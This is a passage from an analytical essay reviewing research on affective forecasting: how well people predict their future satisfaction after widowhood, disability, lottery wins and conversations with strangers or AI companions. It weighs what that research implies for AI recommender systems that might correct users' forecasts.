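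It is not obvious what advice a system should give to lower a young user's expectations, because that depends on which expectations are too high. In Schwandt's example, young people who overestimate how much they will earn will save too little, while those who overestimate how much satisfaction a given income will bring will save too much or work too hard for promotion. Either mistake would produce the same error in the survey, so the data can't show which one people are making.

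Schwandt found that less-educated people made larger individual errors than better-educated people, but their average error was smaller, both when young and when old, because more of their errors cancelled out.

East Germans after the fall of the Berlin Wall are a clear case of a whole population mispredicting its future life satisfaction. Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields (2003) followed 2,725 of them in *How Well Do Individuals Predict Their Future Life Satisfaction?*

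| Year of forecast | Average forecast | Average satisfaction five years later | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.31 | 6.38 | +0.93 |
| 1992 | 6.97 | 6.33 | +0.64 |
| 1993 | 6.74 | 6.41 | +0.33 |
| 1994 | 6.58 | 6.55 | +0.03 |

The error disappeared mainly because people lowered their forecasts. They did so before any of those forecasts could be checked, since a 1991 forecast didn't come due until 1996, so they must have learned from how life was going rather than from seeing a forecast fail. The published version, *How well do individuals predict their future life satisfaction?* (2009), likewise finds that average expectations became correct in 1994, and adds that West Germans were also too optimistic at first, though less so.

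Unforeseen adaptation is probably not the main explanation here. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had promised East Germans "blooming landscapes", and many seem to have believed him. They were wrong about the economy, but they may have correctly predicted how satisfied a flourishing one would have made them.

People also seem to learn from their own experience. In an exploratory analysis, Odermatt and Stutzer found smaller prediction errors among people who were marrying or losing a job for the second time. Few people are widowed more than once, though, so few can learn this way how widowhood will affect them.

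### Does a seven always mean the same thing?

All these comparisons assume that people use the scale in the same way at both interviews. Schwandt gives the example of someone whose 7 at age 40 describes the same satisfaction as her 8 at age 35. If she correctly predicted at 35 that her satisfaction wouldn't change, she would still look too optimistic.

Widowhood could produce the opposite illusion. Suppose that in the first year a widow rates her life 5 and predicts the same rating five years later. Over those years she comes to expect less, and so rates much the same life a 7. Her forecast would look too pessimistic, although her life felt no better.

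Odermatt and Stutzer point out that a change in standards at the moment of bereavement would not bias the comparison, because the forecast and the outcome both come after it. Only a change during the following five years could make an accurate forecast look wrong. To look for one, they used a question on which people rate how satisfied they were a year earlier. People presumably apply the same standard to both years when they rate them in one interview. If the widow's standards have fallen over the year, she should now rate last year higher than she did at the time.

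For widowhood and unemployment, the researchers found no significant difference between the two ratings of the same year. They couldn't apply the test to disability or marriage because people in the available sample showed no systematic adjustment after those events.

The test is reassuring about widowhood but not decisive, because it relies on memory. If the widow remembers her first year alone as worse than she found it at the time, this could cancel out the effect of lower standards, and the ratings would match even though her standards had fallen. The Happier Lives Institute describes kidney patients who, after a transplant, remembered their earlier quality of life as much lower than they had reported it. Researchers are still studying how well people judge such changes. *Retrospective Perceptions of Life Satisfaction Change* (2025), for example, compares remembered changes in life satisfaction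 with measured ones.

No comparable test supports the age pattern. Schwandt sees no plausible reason why people would change how they use the scale in a way that produced it. But people might become more demanding through their thirties and forties, then easier to please once they retire.

A survey rating can't easily show whether the widow's forecast was wrong. She might say 7 because she asks less of life and is truly content with it, which would mean she has adapted and her forecast was wrong, or because she now describes the same feeling with a higher number, which would mean it was right.

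### Lottery winners

Many people know the idea of adaptation through one small study. *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman and two colleagues, compared 22 winners of large prizes with a comparison group of 22 people and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the comparison group and took less pleasure in ordinary events. The study is popularly retold as showing that people adapt to everything, good or bad.

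A sample of twenty-two winners is too small to support that claim, because even a sizeable gain in happiness could easily go undetected. Kim and Oswald (2019), in *Happy lottery winners and LT bias*, add that 32 percent of the winners had no educational qualifications, compared with 18 percent of the comparison group, and that the analysis did not adjust for this. They also suspect that the people who agreed to an interview were not typical.

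Larger lottery studies have also been hard to interpret, because people who win more have usually bought more tickets, and someone who spends $1,000 to win $1,000 has no reason to be happier. In Kim and Oswald's sample of 5,626 mostly older Singaporeans, the average player had spent about 1,690 Singapore dollars on tickets in a year and won about 350. Larger winnings were linked to higher life satisfaction, but the link was detectable only when the analysis accounted for this spending.

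Kim and Oswald call the improvement "substantial", but that is hard to reconcile with their main estimate for life satisfaction, which implies that a win ten times larger goes with a rise of about 0.007 points on a five-point scale. Most of these wins were small, so the result is little evidence of what a fortune would do.

A Swedish survey provides much better evidence about winning a fortune. In 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 lottery players, just over 400 of whom had won at least 1.5 million kronor. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the big winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won less or nothing, and this difference lasted for more than ten years after the win. Most still had much of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They were also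 slightly happier, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A lottery player who expects a jackpot to make her permanently more satisfied with her life therefore seems to be right, at least about the direction. If she expects to feel much happier from day to day, the evidence supports her less. She may also expect too much from the money. In Stockholm University's *Does winning the lottery make you happier?*, Lindqvist says an unmarried person would need to win several million to become as happy as a married one, though he adds that marriage may not be what makes married people happier.

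Other results are mixed. Gardner and Oswald, in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, found that Britons who had won between £1,000 and £120,000 had better mental health two years later. But Kim and Oswald note that the winners showed no benefit in the first year, whereas adaptation would produce an early benefit that fades. They also cite a well-designed Dutch study that found no significant effect on happiness. Oswald and Winkelmann, in *Lottery Wins and Satisfaction*, report that winners in German panel data became more satisfied with their income.

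The Swedish survey measured how satisfied winners were but not how satisfied they had expected to be. It therefore shows that people adapt incompletely to wealth, but not whether they fail to foresee that adaptation.

### Disability and illness

Disability is the strongest counterexample to the popular view that people adapt to major life events. Odermatt and Stutzer counted people as disabled once officials had certified that their capacity to earn a living had fallen by at least 30 percent. Five to six years later, their satisfaction was still 0.291 points below its usual level, and among people disabled for longer it was 0.367 points below. These averages include people who had recovered.

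People who overestimate a lasting loss may still be more accurate, on average, than someone who assumes that losses don't last. The newly disabled, for example, forecast a lasting loss of 0.491 points, and the actual loss was 0.291. They overestimated it by 0.200 points, whereas a system that assumed complete adaptation would have underestimated it by 0.291. The same assumption would have been very accurate for the widowed, but only slightly more accurate than people's own forecasts for the unemployed (an error of 0.161 points against 0.214).

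Studies of illness often seem to show more complete adaptation. The Happier Lives Institute describes research by Riis and colleagues on people with kidney failure who depended on dialysis, a treatment in which a machine cleans the blood. On a scale from −2 to +2, the patients' average mood was 0.7, compared with 0.8 for healthy people. Healthy people imagined they would average −0.4 if they were patients. In another study, healthy people expected those with conditions such as diabetes or epilepsy to rate their happiness at 3.9 out of 9, but the actual average was 5.9.

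Healthy people think these patients' lives are worse than they are. But the studies compare different people at one time, so they can't show how much wellbeing the patients had lost. The dialysis patients thought their mood would be 1.2 if they were healthy, well above what healthy people reported. Either they had forgotten what ordinary health feels like, or they knew something about their own loss that the comparison doesn't capture. The dialysis figures also measure mood, not life satisfaction.

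People may adapt less well when they can hope for a cure. Smith and colleagues studied patients after bowel surgery that left them with an opening in the abdomen for waste. Patients whose operation could later be reversed were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. Few people would predict this, and an AI system that recommended the option that seemed better would make the same mistake.

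People can also underestimate how long suffering lasts. The institute argues that they adapt less to chronic pain and depression than to many physical disabilities, because pain and low mood keep drawing their attention. Respondents in a study by Greene and colleagues instead predicted that people would adapt better to depression than to paraplegia. They were judging other people's lives, so the study is only indirect evidence of how people forecast their own. But if people make the same mistake about themselves, telling someone with depression that bad feelings usually fade sooner than expected could discourage them from seeking treatment they need.

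## Pleasures that people underestimate

Some psychologists argue that people expect too little from several ordinary pleasures, including talking to strangers, writing to old friends and spending money on others. Most of the errors described so far are overestimates, such as expecting too much misery from a bad grade. If people make both kinds of error, a designer can't meet the second premise, which requires knowing the direction of the error in advance, just by making all forecasts less extreme.

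People may already know that an activity makes them happier, in which case they haven't underestimated it. They can also enjoy something more than they expected even if it does them no more good than what they would otherwise have done. A designer needs evidence that an activity benefits people before recommending it, and evidence that people underestimate it before doubting a user who says she won't enjoy it.

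### Strangers on a train

Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder published the best-known example in 2014. They randomly told train and bus commuters in the Chicago area to talk to a stranger, keep to themselves or travel as usual. Those who talked to a stranger reported the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, who only imagined the three journeys, expected talking to be the least pleasant, so if the finding is right, people rank their options backwards.

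Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, in *Hello, stranger?*, later ran a larger version on trains in and out of London. They improved on the Chicago study by having the same people make the forecasts and take the journeys, instead of using a separate group for each. They recruited 466 commuters on station platforms, offering each a £10 gift card, and 383 completed the surveys before and after the journey. Before travelling, commuters predicted how happy, sad and pleasant the journey would be on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 meant the same as normal. Afterwards, they rated the actual journey on the same scale.

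| Instruction | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone with your thoughts | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Travel as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Talking was again more pleasant than either alternative, by about half a standard deviation. Earlier participants had predicted the reverse, but the Londoners correctly expected talking to be the most pleasant option. They underestimated how pleasant it would be by only 0.17 standard deviations.

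Even that small error may have little to do with conversation, because people who travelled as usual underestimated their journeys by slightly more. They rated the journey 0.41 points better than normal, so something about taking part, perhaps the gift card, seems to have cheered everyone up or made their answers more generous. Commuters expected talking to be 0.54 points better than travelling as usual, and it was 0.48 points better. They expected too little from talking only in comparison with solitude, predicting a difference of 0.33 points when the actual difference was 0.54.

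Part of the difference from Chicago may come from the wording of the instructions. Schroeder and colleagues had unknowingly used an early draft that asked Londoners to imagine having succeeded in talking to someone, whereas the Chicago forecasters had imagined trying to. The researchers therefore asked another 148 London commuters for forecasts, using one wording or the other. Those who imagined succeeding expected a score of 1.00, and those who imagined trying expected 0.48.

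So the wording matters, but it doesn't reproduce the Chicago result. Even people who imagined trying to talk did not expect it to be worse than solitude (0.22) or their usual journey (0.24). Something else must have led people in Chicago to rank talking last. The instructions there asked people to "make a connection", which may sound more daunting than having a chat, and the two cities may differ.

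The Londoners seem to have worried about rejection. On average, they thought only 25 percent of their fellow passengers would be willing to talk, yet 78 percent of those told to start a conversation managed to have one. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a commuter needs only one willing passenger and can pick whoever looks friendliest. Those who failed generally said they couldn't find anyone to talk to, not that someone had rebuffed them. One "chickened out" after seeing everyone on their phones with earplugs in.

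A commuter may know that she would enjoy a chat with another passenger but keep quiet because she expects a snub. Her mistake is about how others will respond. A system could tell her how often such attempts succeed without disputing her prediction that she would enjoy the conversation.

This mistake can also keep people from discovering it. Epley and his co-workers point out that people who avoid something because they expect little from it get less feedback. Someone who overrates beach holidays can find that out by going on them, but someone who never talks to strangers has no chance to learn that they underrate it. In another of the Chicago experiments, taxi passengers who often chatted to drivers expected to enjoy it, while those who rarely did expected to prefer silence. Both groups had a more pleasant ride when they talked.

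Two of the London study's three authors had also run the original, so it was not an independent replication. Evidence from other researchers is mixed on whether people foresee the pleasure of social contact. Schroeder and colleagues describe workshops and week-long field experiments in which Sandstrom and Boothby found that people consistently underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to strangers. Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations and experiences of screen time, social interaction, and solitude*, found that people both expected and reported better moods from face-to-face contact.

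### Volunteers, guesses and the next day

Some commuters who hated the idea of talking to a stranger left the London study. After hearing their instructions, 11 percent of those told to talk dropped out, compared with 4 percent told to travel as usual and 1 percent told to sit alone. The talking group's average therefore leaves out some of the people who would have enjoyed talking least.

There were too few of them to explain away the benefit. Even if a tenth of the talkers had been people who rated their journey −1, the group's average would have fallen from 0.89 to about 0.70, still well above 0.41. But commuters who were late, tired or in a bad mood probably never agreed to take part, and nobody knows how they would have felt about a chat.

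Participants told to talk may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. They were asked about their happiness, given a card urging them to strike up a conversation, and then asked about their happiness again, so the hypothesis wasn't hard to work out. But people who only wanted to please might also have reported more productive journeys, and the talkers did not. The 28 people who were told to talk but didn't had read the same card as the talkers, yet they rated their journeys 0.37 on average, much like the other two groups. That is only mildly reassuring, because they knew they had not done what the researchers asked.

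The London surveys covered only one journey. Talkers said they were more likely than the others to talk to someone the next day, but their average was still only 1.46 on a scale from 0 to 4. The British Psychological Society notes that a regular commuter may fear getting stuck with the same person every day, which is a good reason to hold back. An experiment with a single conversation leaves out that risk. A commuter who says she would rather not talk may be predicting how she would feel about doing it every morning for a year, and the experiment does not show that she is wrong.

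People may underestimate how well the pleasure of a conversation lasts. Schroeder and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people correctly predicted how much they would enjoy the opening minutes with a stranger but underestimated how much they would enjoy carrying on. In London, too, people who talked for longer underestimated their enjoyment of the journey by more, though this is weaker evidence because people prolong conversations that are going well. If the laboratory result holds up, people in conversation expect a feeling to fade faster than it does, which is the reverse of the error that widowed people make.

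### Old friends and gifts

FORRT lists one successful replication of *The surprise of reaching out: Appreciated more than we think* (Liu and colleagues, 2023). As the subtitle indicates, people misjudge how the recipient of a message will feel. Someone can underestimate how pleased an old colleague will be to hear from her and still predict her own feelings perfectly, so the replication is not evidence of an error in affective forecasting. However, a person who doubts her welcome may well stay silent and miss something she would have enjoyed.

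*People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends* reports an experiment with about 600 participants in which only 36.8 percent sent a message to an old friend. The researchers had predicted that more people would write if they were given a message to read, with or without added encouragement. Fewer did (33 and 35 percent, against 42 percent of those who received neither), though the differences could easily be chance. People may hesitate for reasons other than a wrong forecast, such as embarrassment about the long silence or not much wanting the friendship back.

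Research on generosity began by measuring its benefit. In 2008, Dunn, Aknin and Norton gave 46 people money and randomly assigned them to spend it on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier afterwards. *Prosocial spending encourages happiness* (Kim, Adams and colleagues, 2022) closely repeated the experiment with 133 people. The original analysis no longer showed a significant difference, but a second analysis, using a more direct measure of happiness, showed a significant difference in favour of spending on someone else.

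The second analysis deserves less weight than the first, because researchers who can choose between measures have two chances of finding an effect. But 133 people may also be too few to detect a modest effect. At least 15 preregistered experiments have tested whether spending on others makes people happier, with mixed results. The larger ones generally support a benefit, particularly when givers have some choice and can see what difference their gift makes.

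There is better evidence that generosity makes people somewhat happier than that people fail to expect this benefit. Experiments that randomly assign people to spend money on themselves or on others test the effect of the spending. To test whether people foresee that effect, researchers also need to collect predictions separately, and Kim and colleagues examined predictions only in follow-up analyses.

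### How solid are the benefits?

Elizabeth Dunn, who co-wrote the 2008 paper, has since become one of the stricter judges of this literature. She and Dunigan Folk published two reviews of experiments on increasing happiness, one covering only preregistered experiments.

Folk and Dunn found little support for much of the popular advice on becoming happier. Scientific American reports that four weeks of performing acts of kindness made no difference to people's happiness. This doesn't contradict the spending experiments, because giving a stranger a present can feel good for an afternoon even if a month of good deeds doesn't make anyone's life noticeably better. But it is evidence against having an AI recommend generosity as a lasting route to happiness.

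Sociability did better in the preregistered review, which concluded that being more sociable may reliably make people happier. But according to Nautilus, the reviewers found only two studies of talking to strangers and two of acting extraverted, too few for strong conclusions. They also warned that where few studies are preregistered, those that found no benefit may have gone unpublished.

Their other complaint was that the comparisons were dull. Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness* quotes their finding that people felt happier after exercise only in comparison with boring activities, such as watching a documentary on bookbinding. The same objection applies to comparing talking on a train with sitting alone with one's thoughts. In London, talking also beat travelling as usual with books and phones, which is a fairer comparison.

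Other researchers have objected that Folk and Dunn defined happiness too narrowly and excluded too many studies, which would make the first review's conclusions premature. The reviews still support a short-term benefit from being sociable, but they were not designed to test whether people foresee it.

### When forecasts should be too low

A designer would like to know before an event whether people are underestimating or overestimating how it will make them feel. Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge (2017) proposed a rule for this in *Impact bias or underestimation?*. They argue that people predicting an event pay more attention to its "specifications", such as its size, duration, probability and distance, than people experiencing it do. For example, someone imagining a prize thinks about whether it is $10 or $100, while someone who has just won is mostly pleased to have won.

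A simple version with invented numbers shows how this produces errors in both directions. Let *x* be the size of a prize compared with a typical one, and suppose that

*experienced pleasure = 5 + x*

*forecast pleasure = 5 + 2x*.

For a large prize, with *x* = 2, the forecast is 9 and the experience is 7, the familiar impact bias. For a small prize, with *x* = −2, the forecast is 1 and the experience is 3, so the winner gets more pleasure than she expected. The error is always *x*, and it changes sign at the typical prize. The pattern reverses for features that reduce an event's impact. If a surprise win pleases people more than an expected one, for example, we would expect forecasters to overestimate the pleasure of the surprise win and underestimate that of the expected one.

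The theory would explain why people overestimate how much an election will affect their feelings but underestimate the pleasure of a chat on a train or, as Moeck and colleagues found, the good moments in an event they dread. Researchers usually study dramatic events, which might be why they so often find overestimates.

Seven experiments in Buechel's *Why Affective Forecasters Overestimate the Influence of Outcome Specifications* support the idea that people exaggerate how much an outcome's details will matter. Forecasters overestimated how much the probability of a good or bad outcome would affect those who experienced it. This gap disappeared when the researchers distracted forecasters from the probability, and also when they drew experiencers' attention to it, which is strong evidence that attention helps cause the gap. The gap was also smaller when the imagined outcome was more emotionally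 intense. Only one experiment extended the finding from probability to magnitude, and the summary describes that evidence as "initial".

But this work comes from people who proposed the theory, and controlled outcomes differ greatly from the choices a recommender deals with. To use the rule, a system would need to know the point where people switch between underestimating and overestimating how good they will feel. In the invented example that point is the typical prize, but nobody knows what counts as a typical conversation or job offer.

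Real events also have several specifications, which can push forecasting errors in opposite directions. Christophe and Hansenne's hospital visitors overestimated how bad unpleasant events would feel, even though the events were practically certain to happen. If certainty dulls an event's expected impact, they should have underestimated it. The events may have been large enough to outweigh their certainty, but a theory that can explain either result afterward isn't yet much help to a designer who has to decide beforehand which way people will err.

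### Chatbots and loneliness

A newer experiment tested AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners. In April 2023, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*) had participants spend 15 minutes on one of five activities. Some chatted with "Jessie", a companion built on a version of GPT-3. Others chatted with the same program but were told it was a person, chatted with a real person, watched YouTube or did nothing.

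Before the activity, participants predicted whether they would feel more or less lonely, and more or less connected, afterwards. Later they answered the same questions about how they felt. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 100, where higher scores meant more loneliness. They also measured participants' current loneliness on a separate scale before and after the activity.

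| Activity | Number of people | Expected score | Reported score | Current loneliness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 43.6 | 34.5 | 33.5 to 26.8 |
| AI presented as a person | 32 | 37.7 | 25.6 | 42.7 to 32.8 |
| Real person | 46 | 36.3 | 32.9 (not significantly lower) | 38.4 to 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 45.1 | 36.8 | 31.9 to 28.8 (not significant) |
| Nothing | 58 | 61.2 | 63.7 (not significantly higher) | 41.2 to 46.1 |

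Talking to a real person reduced loneliness, and people more or less foresaw it. YouTube did not significantly reduce loneliness, yet it left people feeling better than they had expected. Only the chatbot, under either description, had a clear benefit that people clearly underestimated. People underestimated YouTube by almost as much as the companion (0.43 standard deviations against 0.47), so prejudice against talking to a machine can't be the only cause of the error.

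The row for a real person also provides a small independent check on the London train study. These people were also about to talk to a stranger, and they underestimated the result by 0.16 standard deviations, almost exactly the London figure. With only 46 people, this underestimate could be due to chance.

The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks, mostly for misunderstanding a question about what the survey had asked. They report that the results hold when these people are included. They also kept only the 37 percent of the deceived group who believed they were talking to a human, so in that row, an unusually trusting group is compared with everybody else.

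A year later, De Freitas and colleagues tried a longer version. For a week, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only rated their loneliness. Another 246 predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each session. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points per session, more than the 4.4 points the predictors had expected.

The researchers call this a significant underestimate, but the evidence is weak. The gap is a tenth of a standard deviation. It wasn't significant on any single day or in the analysis that accounted for repeated answers from the same person. It was significant only when they pooled all seven days in a test that treats each day's rating as if it came from a different person, which makes the result look more certain than it is. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised people's expectations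 by 2024. If so, a correction measured in 2023 would have been out of date within a year.

The relief looks real but brief. Each session reduced loneliness by about 0.2 standard deviations, but over the week loneliness fell at least as fast among people who only filled in the survey, so there is no sign that the relief built up from day to day. More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the survey group (23 percent against 14), though the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

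Asking people about loneliness just before and just after a chat may also hint at the expected answer. In a further experiment with 713 people, the researchers removed that cue by asking only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those given a chatbot that could do only grammar, simple sums and unit conversion. But a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything else may have left people feeling worse than no chatbot would.

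A week is too short to show whether nightly chats with an AI companion add to a person's social life or replace part of it. If they replace calls to friends, someone could feel better after every chat and still become lonelier over a year. Dunn and her co-workers addressed these longer-term questions in two 2026 papers. One compares a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen human peer over time, and the other examines whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness or the reverse. Users' forecasts of how a chat will feel, and the evidence that they slightly underestimate it, have little bearing on either question.

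### Which way to correct

These results show that a single correction applied to every forecast cannot satisfy the second premise. Levine and colleagues found an average overestimate of 0.55 standard deviations. If a system lowered the London commuters' forecasts by that much, it would predict about 0.23 for a journey spent talking. The commuters themselves predicted 0.73 and later reported 0.89, so the correction would make the average error about four times as large.

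A special rule for sociable activities would not be safe either. If the system corrected only the forecast for talking, raising it to 0.89, it would tell commuters that talking beats their usual journey by 0.70 points. The real difference was 0.48, and the commuters had predicted 0.54. To improve on their predictions, the system would have to know the error in both forecasts, including the one for the usual journey, which nobody had set out to study.

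## Do wrong forecasts lead to worse choices?

A wrong forecast matters when it changes what someone does. If a commuter underestimates how much she will enjoy talking to strangers but talks to them anyway, her error does her no harm. Psychologists call it miswanting when people choose something because they wrongly predict how much they will like it.

Suppose a man turns down a job near home for a better-paid one in another city. To show that a wrong forecast led him to make the worse choice, researchers would need evidence that he would have been happier at home, that he had expected otherwise, and that a correct forecast would have changed his mind. Nobody can observe how happy he would have been if he had stayed. The best substitute is to assign similar people to the two options at random and compare them. But random assignment removes the choice that researchers want to explain, so a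 convincing test needs some people who choose for themselves and others who are assigned an option at random.

Most forecasting studies don't measure choices. The founding studies dealt with events people don't choose, such as tenure decisions, rejection letters and football results. The harms Wilson and Gilbert attribute to bad forecasts are mostly conjectures. For example, they write that patients who underestimate how well they will adapt to an ostomy bag "might" choose the wrong treatment, and that people who expect too much from cosmetic surgery might be too willing to have it.

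The dating game is a partial exception. People who imagined losing it chose more of a mood-lifting herbal drug than people who actually lost. This suggests that a wrong forecast can affect a decision, though choosing a bit more of a herbal drug is not obviously a bad decision.

Wilson and Gilbert describe a similar hint from work in which most people refused an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3. People predicted that losing would affect them more than winning, but the two feelings were about equally strong. If so, refusing the bet looks like a small mistake, because it was emotionally neutral and worth $1 on average. To show that the forecast caused the refusal, researchers would have to correct the forecast and see whether people then accepted the bet.

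### A lottery for dormitories

Researchers often cite *Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003), a study of student housing, as evidence that people want the wrong things. As Wilson and Gilbert describe it, college students predicted how happy they would be overall a year after a lottery put them in a desirable or an undesirable dormitory. They expected the result to make a large difference, but a year later students in the two kinds of dormitory were almost equally happy.

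Because the lottery was random, the similar averages are good evidence that the dormitory itself mattered little. But the students didn't choose their dormitories, so the study can't link their forecasts to a decision. If they had chosen, picking the desirable dormitory would have harmed them only if they had given up something for it, such as money or living near friends. The question was also about overall happiness, and Levine and colleagues suspect that this wording exaggerates the error.

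### Keeping the chance to change one's mind

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) studied miswanting more directly by looking at the right to reverse a decision, which people often pay for. They taught Harvard students to print photographs. Each student made two prints, then kept one and gave up the other. Some had a few days to swap them, while for others the decision was final.

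Over the next few days, students whose decision was final grew fonder of the print they had kept, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap did. Other students, who only predicted their feelings, expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Gilbert and Ebert think that people start to make the best of an outcome once they are stuck with it, but don't foresee doing so.

Students who knew that their decision was final might have chosen more carefully, so in a second experiment students chose between two art posters and learned only afterwards whether they could exchange their choice. Fifteen minutes later, the 14 students who could not exchange their poster had moved it up by an average of 0.71 places in their ranking of nine posters, while the 15 who could had moved it down by an average of 0.07. Forecasters again expected no effect.

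The researchers then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather take part in. Sixty-six percent preferred the version that allowed exchanges, although people in that version had ended up liking their poster less.

This looks like miswanting, but the evidence comes from separate groups. One group of students chose between the two versions but never received a poster, while the students who received one didn't choose its version. The first group also made no forecasts, so the study can't show that a wrong forecast explains their preference. Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that people may value the freedom to change their minds for its own sake. In the photography study, students who could swap and students who couldn't were about equally content with the arrangement they had.

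The samples were small, and liking a poster slightly more is weak evidence of a better life. These results don't justify a shopping assistant steering customers away from shops that accept returns, especially since customers may need to return shoes that don't fit.

### Comparing options and living with one

*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) argues that people make mistakes because they compare options side by side but experience them one at a time. A house buyer notices that one kitchen is bigger than another, but once she has moved in, she rarely thinks about the kitchen she didn't buy. "Distinction bias" is Hsee and Zhang's term for people's tendency, when comparing options, to overestimate how much a difference in amount will affect their happiness. They expect people to do better with differences in kind, such as an interesting job versus a tedious one, because people feel those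 without a comparison.

In their first study, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them. The rest saw only one figure. Everyone used a scale from 1 to 9.

| Copies sold | Happiness predicted by people comparing all four | Happiness imagined by people who saw only this figure |
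|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

People who compared the figures thought selling 240 copies instead of 80 would add 5.2 points to their happiness. The groups who saw only one of those figures differed by 0.72 points. The effect disappeared in a version that used a professor's grades instead of sales, presumably because students know what a B means without seeing an A beside it.

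Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 online workers. The poem result replicated, but a second result, about tasks involving lists of pleasant or unpleasant words, did not. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* lists only this replication and records its outcome as "mixed".

The failure to replicate the word-list study is awkward for the theory because that study provided the more relevant evidence. In the original, Hsee and Zhang compared predictions with the feelings of people who had actually done the tasks. The poem study replicated, but nobody in it sold a book, so it shows only that people imagine an outcome differently when they can compare it with others.

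Anvari and colleagues did not repeat the study that comes closest to demonstrating miswanting. In that study, Hsee and Zhang let students in China choose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Among those choosing for themselves, 65 percent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students were given one option without knowing about the other, then rated the experience from −4 to +4. The average rating was 2.41 for writing about a success and −0.71 for writing about a failure.

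If the ratings follow bell curves, a difference this large means that a random student from the success group would be happier than one from the failure group about nine times in ten. So most of those who chose the failure would probably have felt better with the success, at least for the few minutes the task lasted.

The evidence that a wrong forecast led them to choose badly is weaker. Students who chose for themselves expected too much from the chocolate. On average, they predicted that the big one would give them 1.29 points more pleasure than the small one, but the difference they later reported was 0.64, which was not statistically significant. They also predicted that writing about a success would feel 3.13 points better than writing about a failure, and they did not overestimate that difference. Their average forecasts therefore favoured the option that most of them turned down. Those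 forecasts would justify the majority's choice only if the chocolate counted nearly two and a half times as much as the task.

The students' forecasts already favoured one option, and correcting the chocolate forecast would only have strengthened the case for it. The chocolate forecast may have decided some students' choices without this showing in the averages, but the averages don't suggest that it explains most of the choices.

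Hsee and Zhang considered whether people were choosing against their own forecasts. They asked 33 more students which option would make other participants happier, and 66 percent picked the failure with the big chocolate. This supports their explanation, but the students were predicting other people's happiness, and in so small a group, a 66 percent majority could be due to chance.

Students who had chosen the failure forecast their experience well once they were thinking about only that option. Just before starting, they predicted that the whole experience would score 0.24, and they later gave it 0.09. A recommender that displays a grid of similar products encourages the kind of comparison that Hsee and Zhang blame for the error. Its designers could try showing options one at a time before concluding that users need someone else to choose for them.

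### Coats, convertibles and houses

Sales records have the advantage of recording real choices. Economists have used them to study projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones. For example, someone shivering at a bus stop may order a heavier coat than she will want for most of the winter.

Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, examined orders for cold-weather items. The temperature on the day of the order has little to do with how useful a coat will be over the winter, so it should not affect how often customers return coats. They estimated that a return was 3.95 percent more likely when the order day was 30°F colder. The effect is small, but the customers reversed the decision themselves, so nobody else has to judge that it was a mistake.

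*Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets* reports a similar pattern in more than forty million vehicle transactions. The weather at the time of purchase strongly affected whether people bought a convertible, a four-wheel drive or a black car. But a sunny day could also bring convertibles to mind, and buying one on impulse does not prove that the owner later regrets it.

Neither set of records contains a forecast or a measure of wellbeing. The researchers infer the forecast from the purchase and, in the catalogue study, disappointment from the return. This is still the most usable evidence for designers, because they can predict from the weather which way a buyer is likely to err. An assistant could ask a customer to look at the order again on a milder day and leave the decision to her.

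Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared home buyers' forecasts of their life satisfaction in five years with the satisfaction people actually reported. Moving into a purchased home was associated with higher life satisfaction, but buyers overestimated the long-term gain.

This comparison includes a major choice, a forecast and later wellbeing, but it can't show how satisfied the buyers would have been if they had kept renting and spent the money on something else. A smaller gain than expected may no longer justify the mortgage, but it is still a gain, and the study provides no evidence that the typical buyer should have kept renting.

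### Major decisions and a month without Facebook

Levitt (2016), in *Heads or Tails*, used a coin toss because we can't observe how someone's life would have gone had they chosen differently. People considering an important change, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, tossed a coin, with one side meaning they should make the change and the other that they should not. Those who made a change reported being substantially happier two months and six months later than those who did not, however the coin landed. This comparison alone doesn't show that the change made them happier, since people with better prospects may be quicker to leave a job or relationship.

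The result of the coin toss, however, was unrelated to anyone's prospects. People whose toss came up for making a change were much more likely to make one, and they were happier six months later than people whose toss came up for staying put. The published version, *Heads or Tails* (2021), reports that they were also more satisfied with their decisions.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that some people would be happier if they changed course. It applies to people undecided enough to consult a coin, and happily married people are unlikely to be that undecided about their marriage. People may also exaggerate how happy they are after a drastic change, to convince themselves that it was right.

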